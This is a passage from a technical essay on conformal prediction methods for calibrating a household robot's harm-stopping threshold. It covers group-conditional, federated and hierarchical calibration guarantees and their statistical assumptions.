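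Jung and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the calibration set, the true miss rate in each group is also close to α. Their proof requires the scores to have a smooth distribution, and the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many episodes. On census data from the ten largest US states, with groups defined by race and gender, the regression came closer to the target in each group than a single threshold or the largest-threshold rule did.

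A second algorithm balances misses among all cases that receive the same threshold. Without this condition, a method could reach 90% coverage by stopping nine times out of ten, whatever the action. The algorithm searches for a group and a threshold value at which coverage is off, corrects that threshold, and repeats.

### Including the new action in the fit

The regression balances misses on the episodes it was fitted to but tends to miss more often on new ones. Duchi cites a formula, derived for normally distributed features and many weights, that puts the shortfall in overall coverage at about (d/n)(1/2 − α). With one weight for every ten episodes and α = 0.1, coverage would be 86% instead of 90%. With ten groups and 2,000 episodes, the shortfall would be 0.2 percentage points. Duchi suggests calibrating at a slightly stricter α to compensate, which worked well in simulations but has no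 proof.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) removes the bias by adding the new case to the regression. In the running example, the robot computes the score s of its next action, adds the action to the calibration set as if it were harmful, and refits the weights on all n + 1 episodes. It stops if s is at most the refitted threshold.

The proof combines the balance argument with exchangeability. The regression treats all n + 1 episodes alike, so if the new action is harmful, it is equally likely to be any one of them. Therefore

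P(new action is in G and missed) = expected share of the n + 1 episodes that are in G and missed ≤ α · P(G),

where P(G) is the probability that a harmful action belongs to G. Dividing by P(G) gives a miss rate of at most α in the group. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the miss rate is also at least

α − d/((n + 1)P(G)).

If a group has 5% of 2,000 episodes and there are four groups in all, its average miss rate lies between 6% and 10%. With ten groups, the lower limit is zero, so the procedure could be much too cautious in that group without violating the theorem.

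In one of Duchi's simulations, refitting the regression for every prediction took 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as fitting it once. The robot can avoid this delay. Gibbs and colleagues prove that each new case has a single cutoff, and the robot stops if the score is below it. When group membership is the only input to the regression, the cutoff is the same for every action with the same memberships, so the manufacturer can compute it once for each combination of groups.

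Gibbs and colleagues also offer a randomised version, which makes the miss rate exactly α in every group, for any sample size and any distribution of scores. In a home with eight episodes, the ordinary threshold at α = 0.1 is infinite, so the robot stops every time. Under the randomised rule, the robot always stops unless the new score is higher than all eight earlier ones. That happens for one harmful action in nine, and the robot then stops with probability 10%, so the miss rate is 1/9 × 90% = 10%. The drawback is that chance decides whether the robot stops for the most unusual actions, so two identical actions can have different outcomes. A manufacturer that only has to keep misses below α can use the ordinary version.

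Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predicting violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration. They replaced group membership with the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. Averaged over 200 random splits, the method reached 90% coverage when they weighted communities by any of these percentages, while a single threshold reached it only when all communities counted equally. The method also improved coverage for communities in the top 10% for each racial group, although the regression did not include those communities as groups.

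### Groups defined by labels, and uncertain membership

In both methods, group membership depends only on features known in advance, such as who lives in the home. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) lets it depend on the label as well. The name refers to Kandinsky's paintings of overlapping circles, in contrast to Mondrian's separate rectangles. A manufacturer could use the method to bound the miss rate for burns, for falls and for all harms to toddlers, even though spilling hot tea on a toddler belongs to two of these groups. As in Mondrian calibration, the procedure tries each possible label, and here it computes a threshold for each one.

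Membership can also be a fraction. If the robot estimates a 70% probability that a visitor is over 75, the threshold includes 0.7 × β_older, and the regression balances misses weighted by these probabilities. The weighted miss rate equals the true miss rate for people over 75 if the probabilities are correct and if, given the information behind the estimate, actual age gives no further information about the score. The second condition holds if the estimate uses everything from which the model computes the score. If the probabilities are wrong, for example because the robot systematically takes older visitors for younger ones, the bound applies to a group that does not match the real one.

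Bairaktari and colleagues tested fractional membership on income prediction in 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state and the state hidden at prediction time. Their method had the smallest average deviation from the coverage target, which stayed stable as they added states. They also tested it on detecting toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by the people mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. The method outperformed the alternatives when groups averaged more than 500 calibration cases. When they averaged 250, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better, probably because two thresholds are easier to estimate than 16 weights.

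The methods differ in what they guarantee for a group G:

| Method | Groups | Miss rate in G | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest threshold | Overlapping | At most α, often far below | Average over calibration sets |
| Jung and colleagues, regression | Overlapping, defined by features | Close to α, with an error that shrinks like the fourth root of 1/n | High probability for one calibration set |
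| Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary | Overlapping, defined by features | Between α − d/((n + 1)P(G)) and α | Average over calibration sets |
| Gibbs and colleagues, randomised | Overlapping, defined by features | Exactly α | Average over calibration sets and random draws |
| Bairaktari and colleagues, one fit | Overlapping or fractional, defined by features and labels | Close to α, with an error that shrinks like √(d/n)/P(G) | High probability for one calibration set |
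| Bairaktari and colleagues, refitted for each case | Overlapping or fractional, defined by features and labels | Within d/((n + 1)P(G)) of α | Average over calibration sets |

Bairaktari and colleagues use randomisation for a more limited purpose, to break ties between scores. They add a little random noise to each score because their proofs require that no two scores be equal.

All these regression guarantees assume independent episodes from one distribution, so they don't strictly apply to the 2,000 pooled episodes, which are clustered by home.

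### What one calibration set guarantees for a small group

Duchi proves a bound for a regression fitted once on a given calibration set, without any assumption about the distribution of scores. For d groups that do not overlap, with probability at least 1 − η over the calibration set, every group's miss rate is at most

α + (4/P(G)) · (√((d/n) ln(n/d)) + √(ln(1/η)/n)).

For a group with 5% of the data, 4/P(G) is 80. Suppose there are 20 such groups, with 2,000 independent episodes in all and η = 0.1. The two square roots are 0.215 and 0.034, so the bound allows a miss rate nearly 2,000 percentage points above α, which is uninformative because no miss rate can exceed 100%. The bound rules out a miss rate of 100% only once there are about 2.2 million episodes, and bringing it within five percentage points of α would take about a billion.

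The regression performs much better than this bound suggests. When groups do not overlap, it sets nearly the same thresholds as Mondrian calibration, where the miss rate has an exact Beta distribution. Under that distribution, a group with 100 independent episodes has a 90% chance of a miss rate below 13.9%. The bound's margin is huge because the proof has to cover every group and every possible threshold function at once.

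Duchi also proves a sharper bound that allows overlap. Its main term is proportional to

√(α · d ln(n)/(n · P(G))).

The factor 1/P(G), which is 20 for the small group, becomes its square root, about 4.5, and the bound depends on n · P(G), the expected number of episodes in the group. But the bound contains an unspecified constant, so a manufacturer can't calculate a number from it. The bound from Bairaktari and colleagues also has an unspecified constant, and its computable part is already 129 percentage points for the 5% group with 2,000 episodes. These results are useful mainly for showing how the error depends on the number of groups and their sizes. Duchi cites a lower bound by Areces and colleagues which implies that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method of this type can improve on the square root of d/n in general.

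Refitting for every new case does not solve the problem. Duchi notes that such procedures cannot guarantee coverage for a fixed calibration set without stronger assumptions. In practice, fitting once and refitting may give similar coverage. Duchi compared them on random fifths of an image test set, using 10,000 calibration images. Overall coverage was slightly below 90% when fitting once and slightly above 90% when refitting.

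To certify an overlapping group, a manufacturer would do better to hold back some of the group's episodes from calibration and count the misses. If the robot misses at most five of 100 independent held-back episodes, the manufacturer can be 90% confident that the group's miss rate is below 10%.

### Merging small groups

Five groups with eight episodes each all have infinite thresholds at α = 0.1. Merging them gives 40 episodes and a finite threshold, the 37th smallest score. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) develops this idea, called clustered conformal prediction, for classifiers with many labels. The method first clusters labels whose scores have similar distributions, then calibrates within each cluster as usual. The same steps work for groups of users, as long as clustering and calibration use different episodes.

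The procedure always guarantees coverage for each cluster as a whole. It guarantees coverage for each group only if all groups in the cluster have exchangeable scores, for example because their distributions are identical. Otherwise, a cluster of five equally sized groups could have an average miss rate of 10%, with 5% in three groups and 17.5% in the other two. The more the distributions differ, the further a group's miss rate can be from the cluster's average. If the share of scores below any cutoff differs by at most three percentage points between any two groups in the cluster, each group's miss rate is within three points of the average.

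The smallest groups most need merging, but their scores provide little evidence of such similarity. With eight scores from each of two groups, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, detects a difference at the 5% level only if the shares of scores below some cutoff differ by at least 75 percentage points.

Another option is to merge groups using a hierarchy known in advance, such as putting wheelchair users and people with walking frames into one group for mobility aids. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) concludes that clustering by score is better for conformal prediction, while a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process. A hierarchy also helps with very small groups because it uses no scores, so every episode remains available for calibration.

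### Borrowing information through the score

A small group's predictions can also use data from other groups without sharing a threshold with them. Survey statisticians have long worked with "small areas", such as counties with only a few respondents. Bersson and Hoff's method for small areas defines the score with a statistical model that uses data from other areas, but calibrates the score only on respondents from the area itself. The rank argument works for any score fixed in this way, so the area keeps its coverage guarantee even if the model is wrong, and a good model makes the prediction sets smaller. Moving a small group's threshold towards the common one, as in the Pew survey experiment, also uses data from other groups, but without a guarantee.

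Borrowed information helps the robot only if it changes the order of the scores within the group. Subtracting the same number from every score in homes with parrots would lower the threshold by that number too, so the robot would stop on the same actions. Training the harm model on accidents with other pets could help if it makes the model better at ranking actions near a parrot by how dangerous they are. The robot would then make fewer needless stops at the same miss rate.

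However, no score can reduce the number of episodes a group needs. If a group has only eight episodes of its own, its threshold at α = 0.1 is infinite whichever score is used. Borrowing therefore suits groups with perhaps 10 to 50 episodes, while smaller groups have to merge with others or wait for more data.

### When the data must stay in each home

Group calibration across homes normally means collecting everyone's episodes in one place, which families may not accept. Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, adapt the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to data that stay where they were recorded. Their method, GC-FCP, has four steps:

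1. Each home computes its scores and sorts them by the exact combination of groups that each episode belongs to.
2. For each combination, the home compresses the scores into a short list of averages and weights, called a T-Digest, and sends it to a central server.
3. The server merges the lists from all homes.
4. The server fits the regression to the merged lists, with the new action included.

Because episodes are sorted by combination, an episode in three groups is counted once but still enters all three balance equations. Every episode from home k has weight π_k/(N_k + 1), where π_k is the share of future actions that the manufacturer assigns to that home. With equal shares, a home with 1,020 episodes has about as much influence as one with 20.

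Wen and colleagues prove that, without compression, the miss rate is at most α in every group for a new action in a home drawn at random according to these shares. They assume that episodes within each home are independent but allow the homes to differ, which suits the running example better than pooling. Compression adds at most sin(π/c) to the miss rate, where c is a setting that controls the length of the lists. This limit is 12.5 percentage points for c = 25, 1.3 points for c = 250 and 0.13 points for c = 2,500.

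Wen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They spread 5,000 calibration images over five clients, which stand in for homes. The kinds of objects pictured differed between clients, and there were four overlapping groups. The target was 90% coverage.

| Method | Lowest group coverage | Highest group coverage | Speed relative to the regression of Gibbs and colleagues |
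|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, pooled data | 85.5% | 93.6% | Not reported |
| Weighted regression, uncompressed | 90.3% | 90.5% | 1 |
| GC-FCP, c = 25 | 88.7% | 93.1% | 34 |
| GC-FCP, c = 250 | 90.2% | 90.6% | 20 |
| GC-FCP, c = 2,500 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 4 |

Strong compression reduced coverage more on medical images of tissue. At c = 25, all five groups fell below the target, and the lowest had 85.3% coverage. At c = 250, the lowest had 89.8%. In a larger test on ImageNet photographs, with 50 clients, 40,000 calibration images and 15 groups, the worst-covered group had at least 90.6% coverage at c = 250 for each of three types of score.

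The compression would achieve little for household robots. A home with 40 harmful actions has so few scores that a T-Digest with c = 250 would keep them all, so the home could just as well send the scores themselves. The method also doesn't guarantee privacy. Wen and colleagues assume a trustworthy server and point out that the lists can reveal group memberships, counts and approximate scores. From one home's list, the server could learn that a toddler lives there and how often the robot has nearly hurt someone.

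The guarantee also averages over the participating homes, so one of them may have a much higher miss rate than the others. The theorem does not cover a home that contributed no episodes, because that home has no share π_k.

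## Hierarchical conformal prediction for a home not seen before

When a customer unpacks the robot, their home has no labelled episodes, so it cannot have its own threshold. Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), Lee and colleagues' method for the average-home guarantee, treats the calibration homes as a sample from a population that also includes the customer's home.

### What has to be exchangeable

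Write the episodes from home k as a list, Z_k = (Z_k,1, …, Z_k,N_k). The new home has a list too, Z_K+1, and its first entry is the harmful action that the robot is about to face. The proof uses the rest of that list, but nobody has to collect it. The K + 1 lists are hierarchically exchangeable if they meet two conditions:

1. Reordering the homes does not change the joint distribution: (Z_1, …, Z_K+1) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(K+1)) for every permutation σ.
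2. For every home k and every possible length m, reordering the episodes within Z_k does not change the joint distribution of all the lists, given that N_k = m.

Three successive random draws produce data of this kind: first a home from the population, which fixes the distribution of its episodes, then the number of episodes, and then the episodes themselves, independently of one another. The number may depend on the home, so a dangerous home may supply more episodes than a safe one. But reordering the homes moves each home's list of episodes as a whole, so the numbers N_1, …, N_K+1 must also be exchangeable.

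### Setting the threshold

HCP changes only the weights in ordinary calibration:

1. Train the harm model on homes outside the K calibration homes.
2. Give each score from home k the weight 1/((K + 1)N_k), so that the home's scores have a total weight of 1/(K + 1).
3. Put the remaining weight, 1/(K + 1), at infinity. It stands for the new home, whose scores are unknown.
4. Sort the scores and add up their weights from the smallest upwards. T is the first score at which the running total reaches 1 − α. If no score reaches it, T is infinite.

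In one line, with δ(x) for a unit of weight at x and Q for the quantile,

T = Q_{1−α}( Σ_k Σ_i δ(s_k,i)/((K + 1)N_k) + δ(∞)/(K + 1) ).

If every home has one episode, this is the ordinary rule with n = K. With 50 homes of 40 episodes each and α = 0.1, T is the 1,836th smallest of the 2,000 scores, while the pooled rule uses the 1,801st. The finite scores have a total weight of K/(K + 1), so T is infinite when there are fewer than 1/α − 1 homes, no matter how many episodes each home has.

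A small example in which homes supply different numbers of episodes shows the difference more clearly. Ten homes have supplied 29 episodes in total, and α is 0.2. The last column gives each score's weight as a fraction of one home's weight.

| Home | Episodes | Scores | Weight of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 1/12 |
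| 2 | 4 | 0.11, 0.18, 0.22, 0.30 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.13, 0.35 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.15, 0.42 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.17, 0.28 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20, 0.48 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.24, 0.61 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

The weight at or below T, counted in homes, must be at least 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. The scores have a total weight of 10, so at most 1.2 may lie above T. The highest score, 0.61, has weight 1/2, and the next, 0.55, has weight 1. If T were 0.48, both would lie above it, and their total weight of 1.5 would exceed 1.2. T is therefore 0.55, and the robot stops when the predicted probability of harm is 45% or more.

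The pooled rule takes the 24th smallest of the 29 scores, which is 0.33, so the robot would stop only at 67% or more. Five of the 29 episodes (17%) score above 0.33. But those five are all of home 10's episodes and half of the episodes in each of homes 3, 4, 6 and 7, so the average miss rate across the ten homes is 30%. The pooled threshold is this low because 41% of the scores come from home 1, and all of those are low.

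### Proof of the bound

Suppose the new home's scores were known, and each of the K + 1 homes had a weight of 1/(K + 1), spread equally over its own scores. Let q be the 1 − α quantile of this weighted distribution. The proof first shows that q is high enough to give coverage of at least 1 − α, then that T is at least as high as q.

1. By the definition of a quantile, scores of at most q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. In other words, if we compute the share of scores at or below q in each home and average the K + 1 shares, the result is at least 1 − α. This holds for every dataset.
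2. Reordering the new home's episodes does not change q. By the second condition, the first episode is therefore as likely as any other in that home to score at most q. So P(s_new ≤ q) equals the expected share of the new home's scores at or below q.
3. Reordering the homes does not change q either. By the first condition, the expected share is the same in every home, so it equals the expected average over all K + 1 homes. By step 1, that is at least 1 − α.
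4. HCP does not know the new home's scores, so it moves their whole weight to infinity. Moving weight upwards can only raise a quantile. Therefore T ≥ q, and P(s_new ≤ T) ≥ P(s_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

Lee and colleagues also show how cautious the method can be. If no two homes share a score, then

1 − α ≤ P(s_new ≤ T) ≤ 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

One of the two 1/(K + 1) terms comes from the weight at infinity, and the other comes from rounding. If all of a home's scores are equal, its whole weight sits on one value, and the running total can overshoot 1 − α by up to 1/(K + 1). For 50 homes and α = 0.1, the chance of a miss is between 6.1% and 10%. If each home, including the new one, has 40 distinct scores, the rounding term shrinks to a fortieth, and the lower limit rises to about 8.0%.

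### Four earlier methods

Dunn and colleagues had already proposed four ways to make predictions for a new group. For the robot, they work as follows.

The first method pools distribution functions instead of episodes. For each home, the manufacturer computes the share of scores at or below t, for every t, then averages these shares across homes. T is the point at which the average reaches 1 − α. Every home counts equally, as in HCP, but the method adds no infinite score to represent the new home. Dunn and colleagues proved only that coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of homes grows. Lee and colleagues noticed that the method is exactly HCP run at the looser level α + (1 − α)/(K + 1), so the miss rate is at most that level for any number of homes. At α = 0.1, this bound is 18.2% for ten homes and 11.8% for 50.

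Double conformal computes an ordinary threshold within each home at level α/2, then treats these K thresholds as scores and calibrates them at level α/2 to get a final threshold T. The new home's own threshold would exceed T with probability at most α/2, and a harmful action's score would exceed the home's own threshold with probability at most α/2, so the total risk is at most α. This bound is usually far too pessimistic. The method also requires the same number of episodes from each home, which a manufacturer can arrange by discarding episodes from homes that have more.

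A simpler approach draws one episode at random from each home and discards the rest. The K remaining scores and the new one are exchangeable in the ordinary sense, so the usual rule applies with n = K. The guarantee is exact, but T depends on which episodes are drawn. Dunn and colleagues applied the method 1,000 times to a single simulated dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, and the upper end of the 90% prediction interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6.

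The fourth method repeats the draw many times. In each draw b, it computes

p_b = (1 + number of drawn scores that are at least s_new)/(K + 1),

and the robot stops if the average of these values exceeds α. In the same test, with 100 draws per interval, the upper end stayed between 2.4 and 2.7. An average of valid p-values is itself valid only up to a factor of two, so Dunn and colleagues could guarantee no more than a miss rate of 2α, although their simulations stayed close to α. Lee and colleagues removed the factor of two. The episodes drawn from a home form a new list, sampled with replacement from the old one, and these lists are again hierarchically exchangeable. Repeated drawing is HCP applied to the new lists. As the number of draws grows, each episode turns up equally often, and T approaches the HCP threshold for the original data.

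| Method | T in the ten-home example | Guaranteed limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled distribution functions | 0.42 | α + (1 − α)/(K + 1) |
| Double conformal | Infinite | α |
| One draw per home | 0.55 in half of all draws, otherwise 0.33 to 0.48 | α |
| Repeated draws | 0.55 with many draws | α |
| HCP | 0.55 | α |

Double conformal fails in the example because a threshold at α/2 = 0.1 requires nine episodes in every home, and three of the homes have only one.

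The improved limits require the numbers of episodes to be exchangeable, whereas the original results for pooled functions and for both kinds of drawing allow any numbers fixed in advance.

### Simulated and real coverage

Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three of the earlier methods at an 80% target. They left out repeated draws because that method approximates HCP. They simulated groups whose members had correlated outcomes, used half the groups to fit a linear regression and the other half to calibrate, and repeated this 500 times. The score was the distance between the predicted and true values, so a wider interval means a larger T and more stopping.

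| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration groups of 2 | Interval width | Coverage, 50 calibration groups of 5 | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooled distribution functions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| One draw per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

The results for HCP and pooled functions follow from the rank of the score each method uses. With ten groups of two, HCP uses the 18th smallest of the 20 scores and pooled functions use the 16th. With 50 groups of five, HCP uses the 204th of 250 and pooled functions the 200th, so the methods nearly agree. For one draw per group, the expected coverage based on rank is 9/11 = 81.8% with ten groups and 41/51 = 80.4% with 50, which matches the simulation.

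With ten groups, one draw per group meets the target on average with narrower intervals than HCP, but its coverage varies more from trial to trial. The reported standard errors imply that its coverage had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points across trials, compared with 8 for HCP. With 50 groups, the standard deviations were 5.6 and 3.1 points. HCP is therefore clearly preferable for 50 homes, because the average width is the same and an unlucky threshold is less likely.

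The double conformal figures are puzzling because, by Lee and colleagues' formula, groups of two or five are too small for a finite threshold at α/2 = 0.1, so every interval should be infinitely wide. The simulation must have used a less strict version of the method, so its results are little evidence of how the version with the guarantee performs.

Dunn and colleagues also simulated very uneven data, in which one group had 1,000 observations and each of the others had five. The variance between groups was 1,000 times the variance within them. With a 90% coverage target and at least 20 groups, pooled functions fell only about five percentage points short, and both drawing methods generally met the target. Equal weighting therefore still works when one household supplies far more data than the rest.

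The example with real data is smaller and uses the reaction times of 18 commercial drivers over nine days of restricted sleep. Each driver in turn served as the new group. At a 90% target, average coverage was 87% for pooled functions, 94% for one draw per driver and 95% for repeated draws.

With few homes, HCP can stop the robot far more often than necessary. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the weight at infinity. Because of that weight, the threshold must cover a fraction (1 − α)(K + 1)/K of the finite scores' total weight, where K is the number of homes. For α = 0.1, that fraction is 91.8% with 50 homes and 99% with ten.

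This matters more when the homes differ more. If they are all alike and supply many episodes, a threshold at the 99th percentile catches about 99% of harmful actions. In the extreme case where all scores within a home are equal, the threshold misses whenever the new home is the worst of the eleven, so coverage is only 90.9% and the caution is needed.

Mallick and colleagues report results near both extremes. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and large differences between them, HCP covered 92.6% at a 90% target, but its intervals were infinite at a 95% target. They also used data from 20 areas of California to predict the incomes of recent immigrants in another area. Incomes probably vary much more within areas than between them, and HCP covered 98.3%. The intervals averaged $531,277 wide, too wide to be useful for predicting a person's income.

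Setting homes aside for training leaves fewer for calibration, which makes a shortage of homes worse. Lee and colleagues therefore adapt the jackknife+, which trains a separate model with each home left out in turn, so that every home is used for both training and calibration. The adapted method guarantees a miss rate of at most 2α. It works only for numerical predictions, so a robot that classifies actions as harmful or harmless cannot use it directly.

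### A random home or a random harmful action

The average-home guarantee gives every home equal weight. The miss rate for a random harmful action from the whole fleet of robots can be quite different, because homes with many such actions count for more in it. The same is true of Noonan's partial solutions and questions.

Suppose that out of every 100 new homes, 80 have ten harmful actions a year and a miss rate of 5%, while the other 20 have 90 harmful actions a year and a miss rate of 30%. The average miss rate over homes is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, so the guarantee holds at α = 0.1. But across the fleet, the robots miss 40 + 540 = 580 of the 2,600 harmful actions a year, or 22%. If the busy homes had the lower miss rate, the fleet's miss rate would be below the average over homes.

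Medical statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the example of dental patients. Those with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones, so an average over teeth looks healthier than an average over patients. The two averages can differ only if a cluster's outcomes are related to its size. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* draws the same distinction between per-patient and per-episode effects, for trials in which patients may enrol again at each new episode of illness. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines for trials that randomise whole clusters such as hospitals, also distinguishes an average over individuals from an average over clusters.

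The right average depends on the purpose. A customer deciding whether to buy the robot wants to know about a typical home, which HCP addresses. A regulator counting injuries cares about the whole fleet. The pooled list estimates the fleet's miss rate, but the proof of HCP does not extend to it, because the new home's correct weight depends on how many harmful actions it will have. A manufacturer can at least report both averages on homes held back from calibration. A large gap between them would show that the robot performs differently in busy homes.

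### Homes with no harmful actions

HCP requires at least one episode from every home. Suppose the manufacturer recruits 50 homes and has people review the robot's actions for a month. The reviewers find nothing harmful in ten of the homes, so those homes contribute no episodes. The manufacturer can treat them in three ways, and each gives a different threshold.

The manufacturer can leave out the empty homes and run HCP with K = 40. At α = 0.1, the scores at or below T must then make up 92.3% of the weight of the 40 homes. The guarantee covers only new homes that would produce at least one harmful action in a month of review. It is valid because the non-empty calibration homes and a non-empty new home are still hierarchically exchangeable. Lee and colleagues use the same reasoning for a stricter method that requires two observations per group. The guarantee for that method applies to a population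 reweighted towards groups that supply at least two observations.

Alternatively, the manufacturer can count an empty home as a home without misses by giving it a single imaginary score below all the others. T then has to cover only 89.8% of the weight of the other 40 homes. HCP now limits to 10% the chance that a new home produces a harmful action during the month and that a randomly chosen harmful action from that home is a miss. If 80% of homes produce any harmful actions, the average miss rate among those homes may be as high as 12.5%. If 46 of the 50 homes were empty, they alone would satisfy the bound, and the robot would never stop.

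The most cautious choice is to treat the empty homes as unknown and put their weight at infinity. With the new home's weight, the total at infinity is 11/51, or 21.6%. This is more than α, so T is infinite.

Leaving out the empty homes is usually sensible, because a miss rate is undefined without harmful actions. Seaman and colleagues similarly distinguish a patient's quality of life after death, which does not exist, from data that someone could have collected but did not. A home where nobody reviewed enough actions is missing data that could still be collected by reviewing more.

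However, the population of non-empty homes changes with the length of the review. Suppose that half of all homes average five harmful actions a month and the other half average 0.1, with the actions occurring independently at a steady rate. In one month, 99% of the busy homes have at least one harmful action, but only 10% of the quiet ones do, so quiet homes make up 9% of the calibration homes. Over a year, 70% of the quiet homes have at least one, and their share rises to 41%. If the robot misses 8% of harmful actions in busy homes and 30% in quiet ones, the average miss rate is 9.9% across the homes selected by a one-month review and 17% across those selected by a one-year review. The guarantee from a one-month review is correct for the first population, but customers keep their robots for longer than a month, so more quiet homes will eventually have a harmful action than that guarantee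 accounts for.

The manufacturer can avoid this by reviewing each home for a month, then continuing to review any home that had no episodes until it has one. Every home is then included, and HCP needs only one episode from each. For a home that averages 0.1 harmful actions a month, this takes ten months on average.

### When dangerous homes supply more episodes

A link between danger and the number of episodes does not invalidate HCP. Cluttered homes may supply longer lists, but the same will be true of cluttered homes among future customers. Hierarchical exchangeability allows this, and equal weighting prevents the longer lists from dominating the threshold. (The generalised version by Mallick and colleagues, which also uses the new home's first episodes, does require that the numbers be unrelated to what the homes are like.)

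The quota of 40 harmful actions per home in the running example makes the lists equally long, except for homes that cannot reach 40 before the project ends. The manufacturer should keep those homes with however many episodes they have, because dropping them would limit the guarantee to homes dangerous enough to fill the quota. A home with three episodes gets the same total weight as one with 40.

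*Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* notes that a link between cluster size and outcome can be an artefact of how a trial is run. Similarly, families who review attentively may find more harmful actions than busy ones. This is not a problem for HCP as long as the new home's imaginary list comes from the same mix of families.

A stopping rule that depends on the scores is more serious, because it breaks the second condition. Suppose the robot runs with a provisional threshold that misses 10% of harmful actions in every home, and each family stops reviewing as soon as the robot catches one. Every list then consists of zero or more misses followed by one catch. In 90% of homes, the robot catches the first harmful action, so the list contains no misses. In 9% of homes, the list has one miss and one catch, and longer runs of misses are rare. Averaged over homes, misses make up only 5.2% of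 a list, about half the true rate. HCP would therefore greatly underestimate how often the provisional threshold misses harmful actions, and could choose a lower threshold.

If families instead stop at the first miss, HCP makes the opposite error and sets T higher than it needs to. For example, if the robot misses 5% of harmful actions, misses make up 16% of a family's list on average. Families may well stop then, because a miss such as the robot putting hot tea next to a toddler gives them a good reason to leave the study. Fixing the length of the review in advance, or the number of harmful actions to find, prevents both errors, provided that families who leave early do so for reasons unrelated to the scores.

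## Guarantees that hold in most new homes

HCP limits only the average miss rate over new homes. Lee and colleagues point out that, by Markov's inequality, up to 1 in c homes can still have a miss rate above cα. At α = 0.1, nearly half of all homes can have a miss rate above 20% if the robot misses very little in the others.

Duchi and colleagues obtain the stronger most-homes guarantee by taking one quantile within each home and another across homes.

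### A quantile of quantiles

The split version of their method has three steps:

1. Train the harm model on homes outside the K calibration homes.
2. For each calibration home, compute the threshold T_k that it would get on its own, using the usual rule at level α.
3. Sort these K thresholds and set T to the ceil((1 − δ)(K + 1))-th smallest. If this rank is larger than K, T is infinite.

Suppose ten homes have thresholds of 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.34, 0.38, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.66 and 0.85 at α = 0.1. For δ = 0.2, T is the ninth smallest, 0.66, so the robot stops in every new home when the predicted probability of harm is 34% or more. For δ = 0.1, T is 0.85 and the robot stops at 15% or more. For δ = 0.05, T would have to be the eleventh smallest of only ten thresholds, so it is infinite. With the 50 homes of the running example and α = δ = 0.1, each T_k is the 37th smallest of 40 scores, and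 T is the 46th smallest of the 50 thresholds.

With both levels set to α/2, this is the double conformal method of Dunn and colleagues.

Two formulas in the paper by Duchi and colleagues contain misprints that affect implementation. The subscript of the quantile across homes counts the training homes as well as the calibration homes. With 100 homes split equally between training and calibration and δ = 0.1, the formula would select the 91st smallest of 50 thresholds. Their restatement of HCP computes the weights from the number of training homes. Both formulas should use only the number of calibration homes.

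### Treating each home as one item

The proof is the rank argument from ordinary calibration, with whole homes in place of single episodes:

1. Imagine computing the new home's own threshold, T_K+1, from its full list of episodes. If the K + 1 lists are exchangeable, so are the K + 1 thresholds, because the same formula turns each list into one number.
2. By the rank argument, T_K+1 is at most T with probability at least 1 − δ.
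3. When T_K+1 is at most T, at least ceil((1 − α)(N_K+1 + 1)) of the new home's scores are also at most T. (If T is infinite, all of them are.) The robot therefore misses at most a share α of the new home's harmful actions.

If the thresholds are all distinct, the probability in step 2 is also at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1). With 50 homes and δ = 0.1, the new home's threshold is at most T with a probability between 90% and 92%.

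The proof assumes nothing about the order or independence of the episodes within a home. It still works if ten harmful actions come from one untidy afternoon, or if the actions become more dangerous as a baby learns to walk. HCP's proof, by contrast, needs the episodes within a home to be exchangeable. The most-homes guarantee still requires people to collect every home's list in the same way, and it applies only to lists collected that way. If families stop reviewing when the robot first catches something, the bound applies only to lists that end with a catch, which is of little use to a customer.

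The bound also applies to a batch of episodes, not to the home's long-run miss rate. With 40 harmful actions per home, the robot misses at most three of the new home's 40 with probability at least 90%. If episodes are independent, a home with a long-run miss rate of 11% has about a one in three chance of three or fewer misses. Up to 15% of homes could therefore have a long-run rate of 11% or more without violating the guarantee. At most 10.3% could have a rate of 20% or more, because such homes rarely have so few misses in 40 episodes.

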